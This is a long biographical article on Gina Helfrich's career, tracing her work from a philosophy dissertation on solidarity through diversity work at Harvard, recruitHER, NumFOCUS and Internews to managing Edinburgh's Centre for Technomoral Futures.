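# Gina Helfrich: career and writing, from philosophy and open-source software to AI ethics at Edinburgh

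## Philosophy at Emory, the Harvard women's centre and a recruiting firm in Austin

Gina Helfrich manages the Centre for Technomoral Futures, a research centre at the University of Edinburgh that works on the ethics of AI and data. She trained as a philosopher, and before Edinburgh she ran a women's centre at Harvard, co-founded a recruiting firm in Texas and worked for two technology non-profits. Her posts, with the dates as far as they are known:

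- 2009: PhD in philosophy, Emory University, Atlanta
- by April 2011 to 2014: Harvard College Women's Center, as assistant director, interim director and then director
- 2015: communications director at NumFOCUS, a US non-profit that supports open-source software for science and data analysis
- 2015 or 2016 (accounts differ): co-founder of recruitHER, a recruiting firm in Austin
- by March 2017: back at NumFOCUS
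- after that: Internews, an international non-profit that supports independent media and digital safety
- since 2022: manager of the Centre for Technomoral Futures

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers often maintain it. Most information about Helfrich's career comes from her employers or from interviews with her, so it covers her job titles better than the results of her work.

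### A dissertation on solidarity

According to *Gina Helfrich*, her staff profile at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Helfrich has a PhD in philosophy, which came with a graduate certificate in women's and gender studies. The title page of her dissertation also lists philosophy as the only field. NumFOCUS, another of her employers, described the degree less exactly as a PhD in "Philosophy and Women's Studies".

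Emory's library lists that dissertation under the name Erin Regina Helfrich. It is a fairly safe inference that this is Gina Helfrich, since the surname, department and period all fit and Gina is a common short form of Regina. The dissertation's title page lists a BA from Boston College in 2003 and an MA from Emory in 2007. Her adviser was the philosopher Pamela M. Hall.

In *Solidarity as Social Transformation*, Helfrich (2009) begins with a problem about human rights. Anyone who claims that all people have certain rights must say what all people share, but human lives vary so much that any such account is hard to defend. A common reply is to recommend tolerance of difference. Helfrich thinks tolerance is too low a standard, and she sets out to say what should replace it.

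She gets there through Martha Nussbaum and Judith Butler, an unlikely pair, since Nussbaum had attacked Butler in *The New Republic* in 1999, under the title "The Professor of Parody". Nussbaum represents liberal humanism here, which bases rights on needs and capacities common to everyone. She objects that social contract theories, above all John Rawls's, treat the people who draw up the contract as the same people whom justice protects. The contractors are "free, equal, and independent", and they come together for mutual advantage. Disabled people, the very poor and, in many settings, women therefore have no part in choosing the principles, and treating them decently becomes a matter of charity. Nussbaum's own "capabilities approach" starts from the outcome a just society ought to reach, whereas the contract theorists rely on a fair procedure.

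Butler, a theorist of gender, starts instead from the people whom any fixed account of the normal human being will shut out, and asks what would make their lives "livable". Helfrich argues that the two agree that a person needs other people to recognise them as human in everyday behaviour. But descriptions of human flourishing tend to become rigid, she writes, while Butler's work is mostly criticism and gives little help with people's practical problems.

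Her own proposal is "ethical solidarity", a relation in which people are disposed to act in support of each other's dignity. She argues that a flourishing life requires social recognition as well as food, shelter and legal rights. Political philosophers have concentrated on just institutions, but she thinks these are not enough, because people whose lives fall outside the norm still face daily insult, discrimination and violence. Individuals therefore have duties of their own. The second chapter describes how a person might come to meet them by acknowledging unearned privileges and becoming "traitorous" to them. Helfrich concludes with what she calls queer humanism, which keeps "the human" as an ideal that is never fully defined and that people widen by imagining more kinds of life as human. Most of her cases concern sexual identity and gender expression, which she thought writers on solidarity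 had neglected.

One worry is that the people doing the insulting are the least likely to take up a virtue like solidarity. Helfrich partly answers this by saying that solidarity should work alongside just institutions, not replace them. She still emphasises personal conduct and culture, and continued to do so in her later jobs. In her acknowledgements she thanks Emory's Center for Women for helping her think through "the practical applications of my work". Her next known job was at another university women's centre.

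### The Harvard College Women's Center

The centre opened in 2006 in the basement of Canaday Hall, a first-year dormitory in Harvard Yard. Two full-time staff and a group of student interns ran it for undergraduates of any gender. According to *College Women’s Center Names New Director* (Lorch, 2015), it supported almost 30 women-centred student organisations and dozens of events each semester. The student groups used its rooms for meetings. One mentor programme matched undergraduates with Harvard and Radcliffe alumnae, and another paired women studying science and technology with graduate students in related fields. A small fund paid for students’ own projects, including the first Sex Week at Harvard.

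Helfrich was assistant director by spring 2011. That April, The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported that the founding director, Susan Marine, would leave at the end of June for a professorship at Merrimack College and that Helfrich would become interim director. It is unclear when the College confirmed Helfrich as director, but her later employers all call her director, without "interim".

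The centre already had some standing among its peers when she took over. *Harvard College Women's Center Holds Conference* (Merrigan, 2010) reported that it had held the first New England Women's Center Conference the previous autumn, where directors of such centres discussed how best to run one. One example of the centre's programme under Helfrich was "Boxers, Briefs, or Neither?", a discussion of masculinity at Harvard held in November 2012 with the Black Men's Forum and the Asian American Brotherhood. More than thirty students came, according to The Harvard Crimson (2012), and the centre's interns said its events seldom drew such a mixed crowd. The event fits with Helfrich's dissertation, which was about making allies across differences of identity.

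It is harder to tell whether all this changed much for Harvard's students, because counts of events and groups measure only activity. In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard’s Women’s Center and what it does* (2020), written some years after Helfrich had left, a student admitted that people sometimes dismissed the centre's attention to emotional well-being as "fluff", but said it had been critical to her own sense of belonging. This is one person's account, and it describes the centre under a later director.

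Helfrich later described the job in an interview with Austin Woman, a local magazine. She recalled sitting on a committee with Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist known for research on unconscious bias (associations people absorb without intending to). Helfrich became interested in unconscious bias, stereotype threat (doing worse at a task for fear of confirming a stereotype) and impostor syndrome (capable people's feeling that they are frauds), and in how all three related to her work at the centre. The magazine also mentions that she served on a "Presidential Commission on the Status of Women" before Harvard. The White House commission of that name dates from the Kennedy years, so hers was presumably a university commission.

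Two later reports suggest that she left the centre in 2014. *How Women Can Get Ahead in Technology*, a March 2017 newsletter item from the Massachusetts Conference for Women, describes her as directing the centre three years earlier, and by September 2014 she had founded a group in Austin. Naisha Bradley, who came from the Kennedy School's Women and Public Policy Program, started as director on 26 January 2015. In 2025 Harvard replaced the centre and two other diversity offices with a new Office of Culture and Community. Langer, a former student worker at the centre, discussed the change in the context of pressure from the Trump administration in a critical column, *What the Empty Basement in Canaday Says About Harvard*.

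### Feminist Hack ATX and recruitHER

Helfrich moved to Austin because she had heard that it had a lively technology scene, and she told Austin Woman that she wanted to "be a drop in the ocean" as one more woman working in it. In September 2014 she founded Feminist Hack ATX, which was open to people of any gender and had an email list and a monthly open coffee. Morris (2015), in *Meet 4 teams moving the needle on diversity in Austin tech*, quotes her as saying that the women-only space other groups offered was valuable, but that hers would concentrate on "building capable and effective allies". She had already written about allies in her dissertation, where she called a person who practises solidarity a "solidary ally".

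The idea for the firm came from South by Southwest (SXSW), Austin's annual technology and culture festival, where Helfrich happened to meet a woman who worked in diversity consulting and decided to do the same. People kept asking whether she would also find candidates for the companies she advised. She knew little about recruiting, so she asked in a Facebook group to speak to a recruiter, and Ashley Doyal answered. Doyal had recruited for a medical staffing agency and then worked at the games company Electronic Arts, where she co-founded a diversity group. Built In's *30 Austin Female Startup Founders You Should Know* (2019) names a third founder, Alexa Loken, who later left. The other coverage names only Helfrich and Doyal.

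Sources disagree about when the firm began. Community Impact, a local newspaper, reported in February 2016 that the founders had launched it in August 2015, and Morris, writing in December 2015, also dated the founding to that summer. NumFOCUS, which had hired Helfrich in 2015, wrote that she left in 2016 to co-found the firm. The press reports must be right about the launch, since one of them appeared before 2016. NumFOCUS may have meant that she left in 2016 to work on the firm full time.

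Before the official launch, the founders asked the public for $5,000 in seed funding, and Latina Lista's *Crowdfunder* shared the appeal with its readers. The founders also talked of expanding beyond Austin, Seattle and San Francisco.

Candidates uploaded a résumé to recruitHER for free and got a call within two business days. Employers paid once the firm had matched them with someone. Before taking on a company, recruitHER asked it a standard set of questions about its current team, work-life balance, remote work, parental leave, career development and whether its health insurance covered transgender employees. Austin Woman described this as thorough screening. Doyal described it more modestly, saying that candidates would at least go into an interview with a better idea of whether they would fit in. That sounds more like informing candidates than screening out employers, and a firm paid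 by employers has a reason not to turn many of them away.

The firm planned to return part of the money to the groups it served. A person who referred a candidate got $1,000 if the candidate found a job within a year, and an organisation got $2,000 for such a referral. A hired candidate whom nobody had referred could direct $1,000 to an organisation of their choice.

Employers could also pay the firm to review their hiring rules, their parental leave and the way they presented themselves to applicants. Doyal recommended judging candidates on anonymous work samples instead of résumés. She also wanted companies to stop asking about applicants' past pay, since this carries past underpayment into the next job. Both founders wanted clear, published criteria for promotion. Helfrich pointed people to Harvard's online bias tests, which measure how quickly a person pairs, for example, women with home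 and men with career. Reaction times are only indirect evidence of how someone hires, though. Doyal's example was more relevant to hiring: when two résumés differ only in the name, people rate the one with a typically American name higher.

The founders mainly argued that companies should hire a varied staff from the start. Doyal spoke of "diversity debt", which builds up while a young company hires people who resemble one another. By the time it has fifty white men in their twenties, women may not apply, and a woman who does join is hard to keep if nobody else there looks like her. Doyal thought the problem was twenty times harder to fix late than early. The number is surely not meant literally, but the mechanism is plausible, because each hire changes what the next candidate sees. Helfrich also objected to the usual vocabulary, insisting that "there's no such thing as a diverse person"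 because diversity is a quality of a group.

The argument from profit is weaker. Austin Woman printed a claim that companies with more women earn a 15 per cent higher return on investment, without naming a study, and Doyal recast this as a button that brings in 15 per cent more customers. Even a sound correlation would not show whether diversity raises profits or profitable companies find it easier to recruit widely. The workforce figures also need care. The magazine put women of colour at 3 per cent of technology jobs, but the firm's crowdfunding appeal gave 3 per cent as the share of programmers who were African-American women, with Latinas at another 1 per cent and Asian women at 4.

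Although she co-founded a recruiting firm, Helfrich did not think recruitment was the main difficulty. She told the Massachusetts Conference for Women that the "pipeline problem", the shortage of girls studying technical subjects, was a red herring, and that the larger obstacle was women leaving the field. She cited research that more than half of women in technology have left by mid-career, and blamed years of small indignities at work. The newsletter does not name the research. Austin Woman, which names no source either, put the share who leave their positions mid-career at 56 per cent and added that only a fifth of those women return to the industry. It would also help to know how many men leave. Her diagnosis does not depend on the exact number, however. She said there was nothing wrong with the women and wanted workplaces to change, which explains why the firm sold consulting alongside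 recruitment.

The firm's known clients include Pandora, RetailMeNot, Electronic Arts, GitHub and Pinterest. This is a good list for such a young firm, but at least part of it comes from Doyal, and one of the companies is her former employer. None of the coverage includes how many people the firm placed or how long they stayed, although Helfrich argues that how long people stay is the measure that matters.

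In 2016 Helfrich and Doyal presented SXSW's *How to Recruit for Diversity and Achieve Inclusion*, a session on how recruitment relates to retention, whether employers should use software to remove bias from hiring, and what white men could do to help. (NumFOCUS also credits her with an invitation to speak at the festival in 2015.) She also spoke at the Texas Conference for Women in 2016, and the organisers' speaker page, Texas Conference for Women's *Gina Helfrich*, describes her role at the firm in the past tense, as she "was co-founder and CEO". Built In still listed the firm in March 2019, but the entry is poor evidence that the business was still operating, because it included Helfrich among the firm's people and didn't mention her leaving, though she had been back at NumFOCUS since March 2017 at the latest.

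## Open-source work at NumFOCUS and Internews

NumFOCUS began in 2012. Most of its founders had close ties to data tools written in the programming language Python. One of them, Travis Oliphant, wrote NumPy, a library for calculating with large arrays of numbers. The founders worried about how such projects would survive, because scientists relied on software that often had no steady funding. NumFOCUS later took in projects in other languages. Its best-known projects include pandas, for working with tables of data, and Jupyter, whose notebooks keep code, results and explanatory text in one document.

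### Sponsored projects, affiliated projects and PyData

NumFOCUS mainly offers "fiscal sponsorship", a term that misleads most people. Helfrich explained in Changelog's *Enabling open code for science at NumFOCUS*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2019, that NumFOCUS does not have a large sum of money to give out. An informal group of programmers usually can't sign a contract or accept a grant because the group does not legally exist, so a sponsored project agrees to make NumFOCUS its legal entity. If a company wants to give money to conda-forge, which packages scientific software, NumFOCUS accepts the money, holds it in an account for conda-forge and keeps a small percentage as an administration fee, which helps pay staff such as the finance manager. NumFOCUS also handles the project's trademarks, invoices, contractors and taxes. Some projects have a narrower agreement, under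 which NumFOCUS is responsible only for how they use grant money.

An affiliated project has no contract with NumFOCUS. It may already have a legal home, as the machine-learning library scikit-learn did. Affiliates get to know the people who run the other projects, and they can apply for small development grants. Helfrich (2019) invited proposals for one round that March, offering up to $5,000 for anything from writing code to holding a workshop. Helfrich told Changelog that NumFOCUS helped projects that already had "some legs", so neither arrangement suits a lone developer who is just starting out.

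PyData is NumFOCUS's series of conferences and local meetups for people who analyse data. The profits from the conferences go to NumFOCUS, and Helfrich said they were almost its only income in the early days. According to NumFOCUS's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), PyData events brought in about $736,000 that year, or 22 per cent of all income, and cost about $398,000 before staff salaries. Nearly $2 million of the remaining income was reserved for particular projects, so PyData provided more than 22 per cent of the money NumFOCUS could spend on itself.

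### Looking for donors

Helfrich joined NumFOCUS in July 2015, after a year at a technology startup in Austin that had laid her off. She was the second full-time employee and worked for the founding executive director, Leah Silen. She was neither a scientist nor a programmer, but Silen thought her experience in universities and the technology industry would suit an organisation that dealt with both. Helfrich called herself "a translator of sorts" between people who used the same software in very different fields. She also wrote announcements for the website. *NumFOCUS Supported Project Data Carpentry Receives Grant*, for example, is about $750,000 for a project that teaches researchers to work with data.

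She left in 2016 to work on recruitHER. NumFOCUS (2017) listed her return among that year's events, so she must have come back between January and March. This time she was both communications director and programme manager for diversity and inclusion. Her title later became Director of Communications and Culture.

Much of the communications work aimed to find donors. Helfrich told Changelog that millions of people knowingly used NumFOCUS tools, but only a few hundred gave money. She had worked on this for a couple of years, and joked that "the failure, I suppose, is partially mine". She thought users didn't know they could donate, because new donors kept writing that they had never heard of the organisation. That is weak evidence, since it comes only from people who gave once they found out, and users who know about NumFOCUS but prefer not to give have no reason to write in.

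Helfrich had other explanations. Some people could not believe that software taught in every introductory data science course might be short of money, and the cause is hard to explain quickly. A charity that fights domestic violence can explain its work in one sentence, but NumFOCUS might help a project with a legal question, and several steps later a biologist might use that project's software in cancer research. Helfrich wanted to publish more stories that traced these steps, but said they took a long time to research.

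Individual donors gave NumFOCUS about $50,000 in 2017, or 1.5 per cent of its income. Even if they had given three times as much, corporate sponsors would still have given more. Helfrich also criticised the companies. She accepted that Google supported the projects, but thought it gave back very little compared with what it probably earned from using them. Open-source licences allow companies to do this, so NumFOCUS had to rely on their goodwill.

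She also said that some projects were wary of accepting money. Maintainers, who review changes to the software and decide what goes in, often have full-time jobs elsewhere. An employer may not mind an unpaid hobby, but once the maintainer earns money from it, the two can end up disputing who owns the work. Other maintainers are too busy to write a grant proposal. NumPy had only recently received its first major grant, even though much of scientific Python depends on it. NumFOCUS did not yet help projects write proposals.

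Helfrich suspected that money would also help a lot with finding new maintainers. Many people send in small corrections, but few learn enough to take over from the person who reviews them. This seems relevant to her point about donors, because training a successor takes time that volunteers lack.

### Diversity and Inclusion in Scientific Computing

The other half of Helfrich's job from 2017 was Diversity and Inclusion in Scientific Computing (DISC), a programme to bring more people from under-represented groups into the NumFOCUS community. NumFOCUS described open-source data science as "highly homogenous" and said that a more varied community would produce better science. AlterConf's *Tackling the Homogeneity of Open Source Communities* (2017), the summary of a talk in Austin about DISC, cites a survey by the code-hosting site GitHub that put the share of men in open source at over 95 per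 cent. The speaker called this paradoxical, presumably because anyone may contribute to an open-source project.

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave DISC a two-year grant that helped pay for Helfrich's post. NumFOCUS announced it on 24 April 2017 without naming a sum. Two grants to NumFOCUS listed on the foundation's *Data Carpentry* page could be the right one: $220,000 in October 2016 or $116,000 in March 2017, each for 24 months. Neither entry has a stated purpose. March is closer to the announcement, but NumFOCUS was already looking for DISC committee members in December 2016, which would fit the earlier grant. DISC's direct spending in 2017 was only $20,941, but this probably excludes Helfrich's pay because salaries are a separate item in the accounts.

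NumFOCUS planned to use the grant for a kit for conference organisers, a review of its existing diversity programmes and research on what kept people out. Helfrich chaired a steering committee, which started work in March 2017. Its ten members included data scientists from Twitter and iHeartRadio, a physics professor on the NumFOCUS board and a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. They met for an hour a month, and most volunteered about an hour a week.

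In the first year the committee wrote a survey for conference attendees and held an introductory data science workshop for women in San Francisco. In November it ran an "unconference" in New York, a meeting where participants help set the agenda. About 45 people came and split into groups, one of which wrote a checklist of ethical questions to help machine-learning engineers avoid unintended bias. That subject is closer to Helfrich's present job than most of what NumFOCUS did.

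The kit became the DISCOVER Cookbook, a free guide to running inclusive events. In *Diverse & Inclusive Events and Conferences*, Rachuta credits the first draft to Helfrich and two other committee members, Jennifer Klay and Reshama Shaikh. Six people at the unconference, including Rachuta, then expanded it. Its practical advice includes setting aside a quiet room and a room for nursing mothers, and offering childcare at the event or grants towards its cost. Organisers should also write a code of conduct and decide beforehand how to deal with anyone who breaks it.

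NumFOCUS's *Welcome to DISCOVER Cookbook* puts a red apple beside measures that achieve a lot for little effort, and a green tick beside ones that achieve a lot but take more work. It sets the minimum for an inclusive conference at all the red-apple measures and at least one green-tick measure. The guide is for organisers who already want to improve, and it doesn't argue why they should. The appeal to solidarity in Helfrich's dissertation had a similar limit, but a checklist is easier to follow because an organiser can book a quiet room without first changing their outlook.

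In *Reflecting On Two Years On The Numfocus Disc Committee* (2019), Reshama Shaikh described what she learned as a member from spring 2017 to spring 2019. Shaikh, who organised two groups for women in technology in New York, had assumed that improving diversity meant counting people from under-represented groups at events and inviting more of them. She came to think that it depended more on whether people felt safe and welcome there. The committee spent the summer of 2018 rewriting NumFOCUS's code of conduct, and Shaikh applied what she had learned to her own groups. She also asked several conferences to adopt a code before she would promote them to her members. Her account is a volunteer's and is friendly to the committee, but it includes specific things she did differently afterwards.

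The Fedora project, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, also used the Cookbook, adapting its own event guidelines from it. The NumFOCUS board considered a proposal for small grants to pay organisers to follow the Cookbook's advice, but put off the decision until it had an explanation of the budget (NumFOCUS, 2018).

Nobody seems to have measured whether DISC changed who took part in open-source science. The committee surveyed people at PyData Seattle in 2017, and Shaikh analysed the answers, but there are no published before-and-after figures. A baseline study of contributors came only in July 2021, two years after Helfrich had left. NumFOCUS summarised the typical contributor it found as an upper-class, highly educated white man from North America or Europe. This sounds much like the problem DISC had set out to solve, but without an earlier baseline it is impossible to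 tell whether things had improved. The Moore Foundation also paid for that study. Grantable's *NumFOCUS INC*, a compilation of tax filings, lists payments totalling $330,500, more than either of the two grants that may have started DISC.

According to NumFOCUS's *DISC Unconference 2025* (2025), 58 people took part in DISC's third unconference, held in São Paulo and online in March 2025, and the committee plans a fourth for 2027. The Cookbook is now in its second version, and the group that worked on it in São Paulo planned a new edition.

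### Internews and the BASICS project

Helfrich left NumFOCUS in 2019. In her farewell post, she wrote that it had grown from two staff and fewer than 10 sponsored projects when she arrived to eight staff, over 30 sponsored projects and 30 affiliated ones. These numbers do not measure her own effect on that growth. She was away for part of those four years, and the board decides which projects to accept. Interest in data science was also growing fast. Membership of the local PyData groups more than doubled in 2017 alone.

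Helfrich then joined Internews, where she became a programme officer for global technology and later a senior programme officer. According to *Internews OSS Lightweight Needs Assessment Toolkit with Gina Helfrich* (2020), an episode of CHAOSScast, a podcast about the health of open-source communities, she managed programmes that helped journalists and human rights groups withstand digital attacks, and others that supported the open-source security tools these groups used. The latter included BASICS (Building Analytical and Support Infrastructure for Critical Security tools).

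The shortage of maintainers that Helfrich had described at NumFOCUS is more dangerous in security software. People keep finding flaws in programs, and maintainers publish fixes. Once nobody maintains a tool, its flaws remain unfixed while more people learn about them. A journalist who uses an abandoned messaging app may see nothing wrong, because the app still sends messages, but someone else may be able to read them.

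Many of these tools depend on very few people. Internews heard from 21 teams interested in BASICS, and about 45 per cent of them had only one or two core maintainers. Of the maintainers who earned money from the work, 65 per cent did it part-time. Most lived in the United States, Canada or Western Europe and had little contact with the people most at risk.

BASICS hired experts to work inside the tool teams, preferably people from the groups that governments and others target. It also helped the teams learn how people used their tools without invading anyone's privacy. To choose tools, Internews checked which ones appeared in 12 digital security guides, because it had no reliable figures on how many people used each one. Many of the guides were out of date, and some tools were too small or too new to appear in them, so Internews also asked its partners in at-risk communities what they recommended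 and asked the teams about their users. Fifteen teams took part from May 2020, including SecureDrop, through which sources send documents to newsrooms, and the password manager KeePassXC. One team, Whonix, stopped after the first stage.

That first stage was a needs assessment. CHAOSScast credits Helfrich with creating the toolkit for it, although Internews lists six earlier models from which it took ideas. It works as follows:

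1. The team rates its own project in ten areas, such as code, releases, governance, user-friendliness, and diversity and inclusion.
2. The team discusses its strategy with Internews, including its strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.
3. The team picks the five areas that matter most to it and answers detailed questions about each.
4. Internews and the team write a "Capacity Action Plan" with goals for roughly the next year.

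The conversation took about two hours. Internews later published a version that any open-source team could use without a facilitator.

The teams gave themselves an average of 4 for code and quality, but only 1 each for governance and for diversity and inclusion. Thirteen of the fifteen put diversity among their five priorities, though on average they ranked it only fourth. Many told Internews that they needed a community of contributors before they could make it more diverse. This is a difficulty for the approach Helfrich had taken in DISC, which began with communities large enough to hold conferences.

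Internews then hired 20 consultants. Fon, a computer engineer from Cameroon, automated part of the release process for the storage system Tahoe-LAFS, and the team said more frequent releases showed users the project was still active. Cleopatra, a technical writer also from Cameroon, rewrote all the documentation for Umbrella. Internews counted 13 of the 20 as members of vulnerable populations. It had wanted experts from the Global South, but eight were citizens of the United States, Canada or Western European countries, the same number as were citizens of African countries.

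Helfrich produced the 2022 report on this work, with what Internews called "important contributions" from Maddie Masinsin and Ella Shoup, so she can fairly be credited as its main author. She also worked on the project she was assessing, and most of the evidence comes from the teams' own ratings and goals.

On a simple average, the 14 remaining teams completed about 62 per cent of everything in their plans, and 81 per cent of the goals that a consultant had worked on. Internews concluded that extra help makes a difference. That is very likely true, but there was no comparison group, and teams may have given consultants the goals that were easiest to hand over. Two teams, KeePassXC and the Invisible Internet Project, did slightly better on the goals that no consultant had worked on.

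The diversity scores are harder to interpret. Twelve of the 14 teams rated themselves higher at the end than at the beginning, but BASICS required teams to have a code of conduct, and most raised their scores partly by publishing one. Internews warned that the scores might not reflect who was on the teams at all.

The practical lessons seem more solid. A new consultant often needed up to six weeks to become useful, so short contracts wasted much of the effort. Internews also advised against assigning one person to more than two teams. It found that the teams were not well placed to recruit people in other countries or people with skills other than programming.

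BASICS appears to have ended. Internews held closing meetings with all 14 teams, and there is no sign of a later round before or after Helfrich moved to Edinburgh in 2022. Four teams found other funding to keep their consultants, which is better evidence that the help was useful than the teams' self-assessment scores.

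## Managing the Centre for Technomoral Futures

Helfrich joined the Centre for Technomoral Futures in July 2022, when it was almost two years old. The centre is part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, which the University of Edinburgh set up for research and teaching across departments. The university had planned to open the institute in the city's former Royal Infirmary in 2021, but at the end of 2022 the centre was still waiting to move in.

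The centre started work in August 2020, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Towards a technomoral future*, but the pandemic was in its first year and the centre did not publicly celebrate its launch until 29 April 2021. The event's programme, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A Conversation on Technomoral Futures*, included a panel with guests from DeepMind and a UNICEF data project. The centre's first five PhD students each had three minutes to present their research over Zoom.

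### Shannon Vallor and the word "technomoral"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has led the centre from the start. She had been a professor at Santa Clara University in California and, from 2018 to 2020, a visiting AI ethicist at Google. She moved to Edinburgh in February 2020. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) is about how AI changes people's idea of what it means to be human.

"Technomoral" is the centre's word for joining technical and moral knowledge. Vallor had already used it in her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*. She argues that universities teach the two separately, so engineers and ethicists seem to have no special need of each other's subject. She thinks this no longer works, because people can't describe a good society without describing the technology in it. She also thinks anyone who wants to change how companies build technology must understand how it works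 and what motivates the people who make it.

One of Vallor's own projects, for example, is about who should answer for harm that an AI system causes but nobody intended. This can be hard to decide. Perhaps no human was directing the system at the time, or so many people and companies helped to build it that none of them fully understands it. A philosopher can say what it means to answer for an action, but needs an engineer to explain what anyone could have known or controlled. The team therefore includes people from philosophy, computing, law and medicine, and its outside partners include the NHS AI Lab and the Scottish Government.

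Each of the centre's first five PhD students had links to two parts of the university, but only one, Savina Kim, had a link to informatics, the university's computing school. The other four combined subjects such as education and sociology, or social science and philosophy. These pairings are useful, but they don't obviously close the gap between technical and moral knowledge. A later student, Bhargavi Ganesh, was also in informatics.

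### Baillie Gifford's gift

The centre's first funding came from Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh investment firm. The University of Edinburgh's *Gift supports digital gains for all* announced that the firm had pledged £5 million to pay for Vallor's chair, a senior research fellowship, up to 18 PhD students over ten years and an annual lecture. The university's *AI as a Force for Good* calls the centre a "£5 million research centre", so the gift was probably most of its starting budget.

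The firm's name was in Helfrich's first job title, "Baillie Gifford Programme Manager", and is still in Vallor's. Baillie Gifford is well known for investing in technology companies, so it has an interest in how governments regulate the things the centre studies. The university promised that the research would be "independent from government" but did not make the same promise about the firm. One of the firm's partners, Nick Thomas, said he hoped for "close collaboration" with the academics, and one of its fund managers, Kate Fox, was on the panel for the 2021 launch. Donors often behave like this, and there is no evidence that Baillie Gifford influenced any research. Still, there doesn't appear to be a public statement of who decides what the centre studies, and one would help.

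The firm's other gifts have drawn more criticism. Sword reported in *Baillie Gifford faces fresh controversy over arts funding* that a group called Art Workers for Palestine Scotland had asked the Edinburgh International Festival to stop taking the firm's money. The group objected to the firm's holdings in two defence contractors, AeroVironment and Babcock, which it accused of helping to enable Israel's actions in Gaza. The same objection could apply to the firm's gift to the university, but there seems to be no published dispute about the centre's funding.

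Vallor has a formal part in the university's decisions about such money. Under the University of Edinburgh's *Terms of Reference* for its income due diligence group, whoever holds the Baillie Gifford chair is automatically a member, along with senior managers such as the finance director. It makes sense to have an ethicist in the group, but she would have an obvious conflict of interest if it ever considered Baillie Gifford.

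In its report on its first two years, the centre also counted more than £4 million in competitive grants from elsewhere. Two awards to Vallor account for about that much: £673,000 for the project on responsibility, and £3.5 million that she and Ewa Luger, a colleague in design informatics, won in November 2022 to direct a national programme on responsible AI. Most of the £4 million therefore funds that programme and does not pay for the centre's daily work.

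### Students, research, events and teaching

The PhD students are the most distinctive part of the centre's work, and Vallor has said they have the most potential for impact. A Baillie Gifford studentship lasts four years and pays a stipend, fees and a research budget. The first five students started in September 2020 and worked on AI and data in agriculture, medicine, social robotics, education and finance. The Edinburgh Futures Institute advertised three more places for 2021. It is unclear how many of the 18 possible places the centre has filled. At least two of the first students, Jamie Webb and Joe Noteboom, were alumni by mid-2025.

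Some of their work reached people outside the university early on. Kim wrote a white paper on fair AI for Smart Data Foundry, an organisation that works with financial data. Webb, who studied AI and decisions about scarce health care, gave evidence at the Houses of Parliament. Ganesh won a best paper award at an American conference on robots and the law, for work with Vallor and Stuart Anderson on how to govern autonomous systems. These examples come from the university's own account of the centre and are presumably among the best.

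The centre had seven academic and three professional staff in February 2026, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Our Team*. One of the academics, the philosopher Emily Sullivan, came from Utrecht in August 2025 to co-direct the centre with Vallor. She brought a €1.5 million European Research Council grant, according to the centre's *Philosophy of Machine Learning Expert, Dr Emily Sullivan, to join the Centre*. Her project is about what happens as scientists and others come to rely on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. She won the grant before she moved, so it is better evidence of the centre's ability to attract researchers than of work it had already supported.

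A wider group of affiliates has no comparable post at the Centre for Technomoral Futures. In January 2026, those listed in the centre's *Our Affiliates* included a PhD student studying how hospitals introduce and evaluate surgical robots, and another working on fairness and children's interests in educational AI.

The centre began its series of public events, the "Technomoral Conversations", in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The first was on the ethics of large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. More than 200 people registered, and the speakers were Iason Gabriel of DeepMind and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then the centre's Chancellor's Fellow. The series has since covered AI's effect on the climate and European and Scottish AI policy. The centre also holds the annual lecture funded by Baillie Gifford's gift. Abeba Birhane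 spoke in 2022 on the limits of fairness, and Michael Veale spoke in December 2023 on how to govern the business model behind AI.

Teaching started with an undergraduate course on the ethics and politics of data, which 40 first-year students took in 2021–22. They learned about ethics in lectures and worked with data in tutorials. One student thought the course should be compulsory for everyone. A master's degree in data and AI ethics followed in 2023–24, taught online and in person. Vallor planned it with academics from several subjects, and much of the centre's academic staff now teaches on it.

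### Helfrich's work as manager

Helfrich has a PhD in the same subject as Vallor, but her post is a professional staff position, not a professorship or a research post. Her present title is "Manager", according to the staff list on the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures* page in August 2026, when Vallor and Sullivan were co-directors.

When Helfrich arrived, the centre described her job as operational management, strategy and "governance infrastructure", which presumably means the rules and committees by which it runs. The Edinburgh Futures Institute now says that she leads operations and strategy and works closely with the director to carry out the centre's mission. Neither description is very detailed. Her colleague Jordan Watson helps with administration, communications and events, and Mary Young manages Vallor's time. That probably leaves Helfrich with planning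 and making sure that students, staff, teaching and events have what they need.

The centre's successes are easy to credit to the wrong person. Vallor won the research grants, mentors the PhD students and has testified to the US Senate. Kasirzadeh was research lead in Helfrich's first year. The first students, the events series and the undergraduate course came before Helfrich. A colleague, Emma Caldwell, covered Helfrich's post for 12 months from August 2024, so Helfrich probably had little to do with recruiting Sullivan, whose appointment the centre announced during that time.

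Helfrich is most likely to have made a difference in the years in between, when the master's degree opened and a new lecturer, Cristina Richie, came to lead its students. A new degree and a growing staff need a lot of organising, but no public source records which parts of it Helfrich did. In her earlier jobs, she helped to write documents such as the DISCOVER Cookbook and the BASICS toolkit. At Edinburgh, her signed work is mainly articles about AI, which she writes alongside her management job.

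She has also represented the centre in public. In March 2023, the Scottish AI Summit listed her, Vallor and Kasirzadeh as speakers for a session called "AI for the Next Generation: Realizing an Inclusive Vision for Scottish AI". It described her as a manager at the Edinburgh Futures Institute with a background in ethics and feminist theory. The centre had planned workshops on "New Perspectives on AI Futures" for early that year, supported by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It meant to present the results at the summit, almost certainly in this session. Helfrich had also worked on inclusion at NumFOCUS. There is no published account of what she said in the session or of whether the Scottish Government used any of it.

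### The AI and Data Ethics Advisory Board

Helfrich is also deputy chair of the university's AI and Data Ethics Advisory Board. She was an ordinary member in early 2023 and became deputy chair later. Vallor chairs the board, so Helfrich works under her there as well as in the centre.

Under the University of Edinburgh's *University Research Ethics Policy* (2022), a researcher who wants to train an AI system on students' essays, for example, applies first to their own school's ethics committee, not to the board. The committee gives an opinion and may suggest changes. If it finds the project unusually complex or new, it can ask for specialist advice on AI and data ethics, but only after the normal review.

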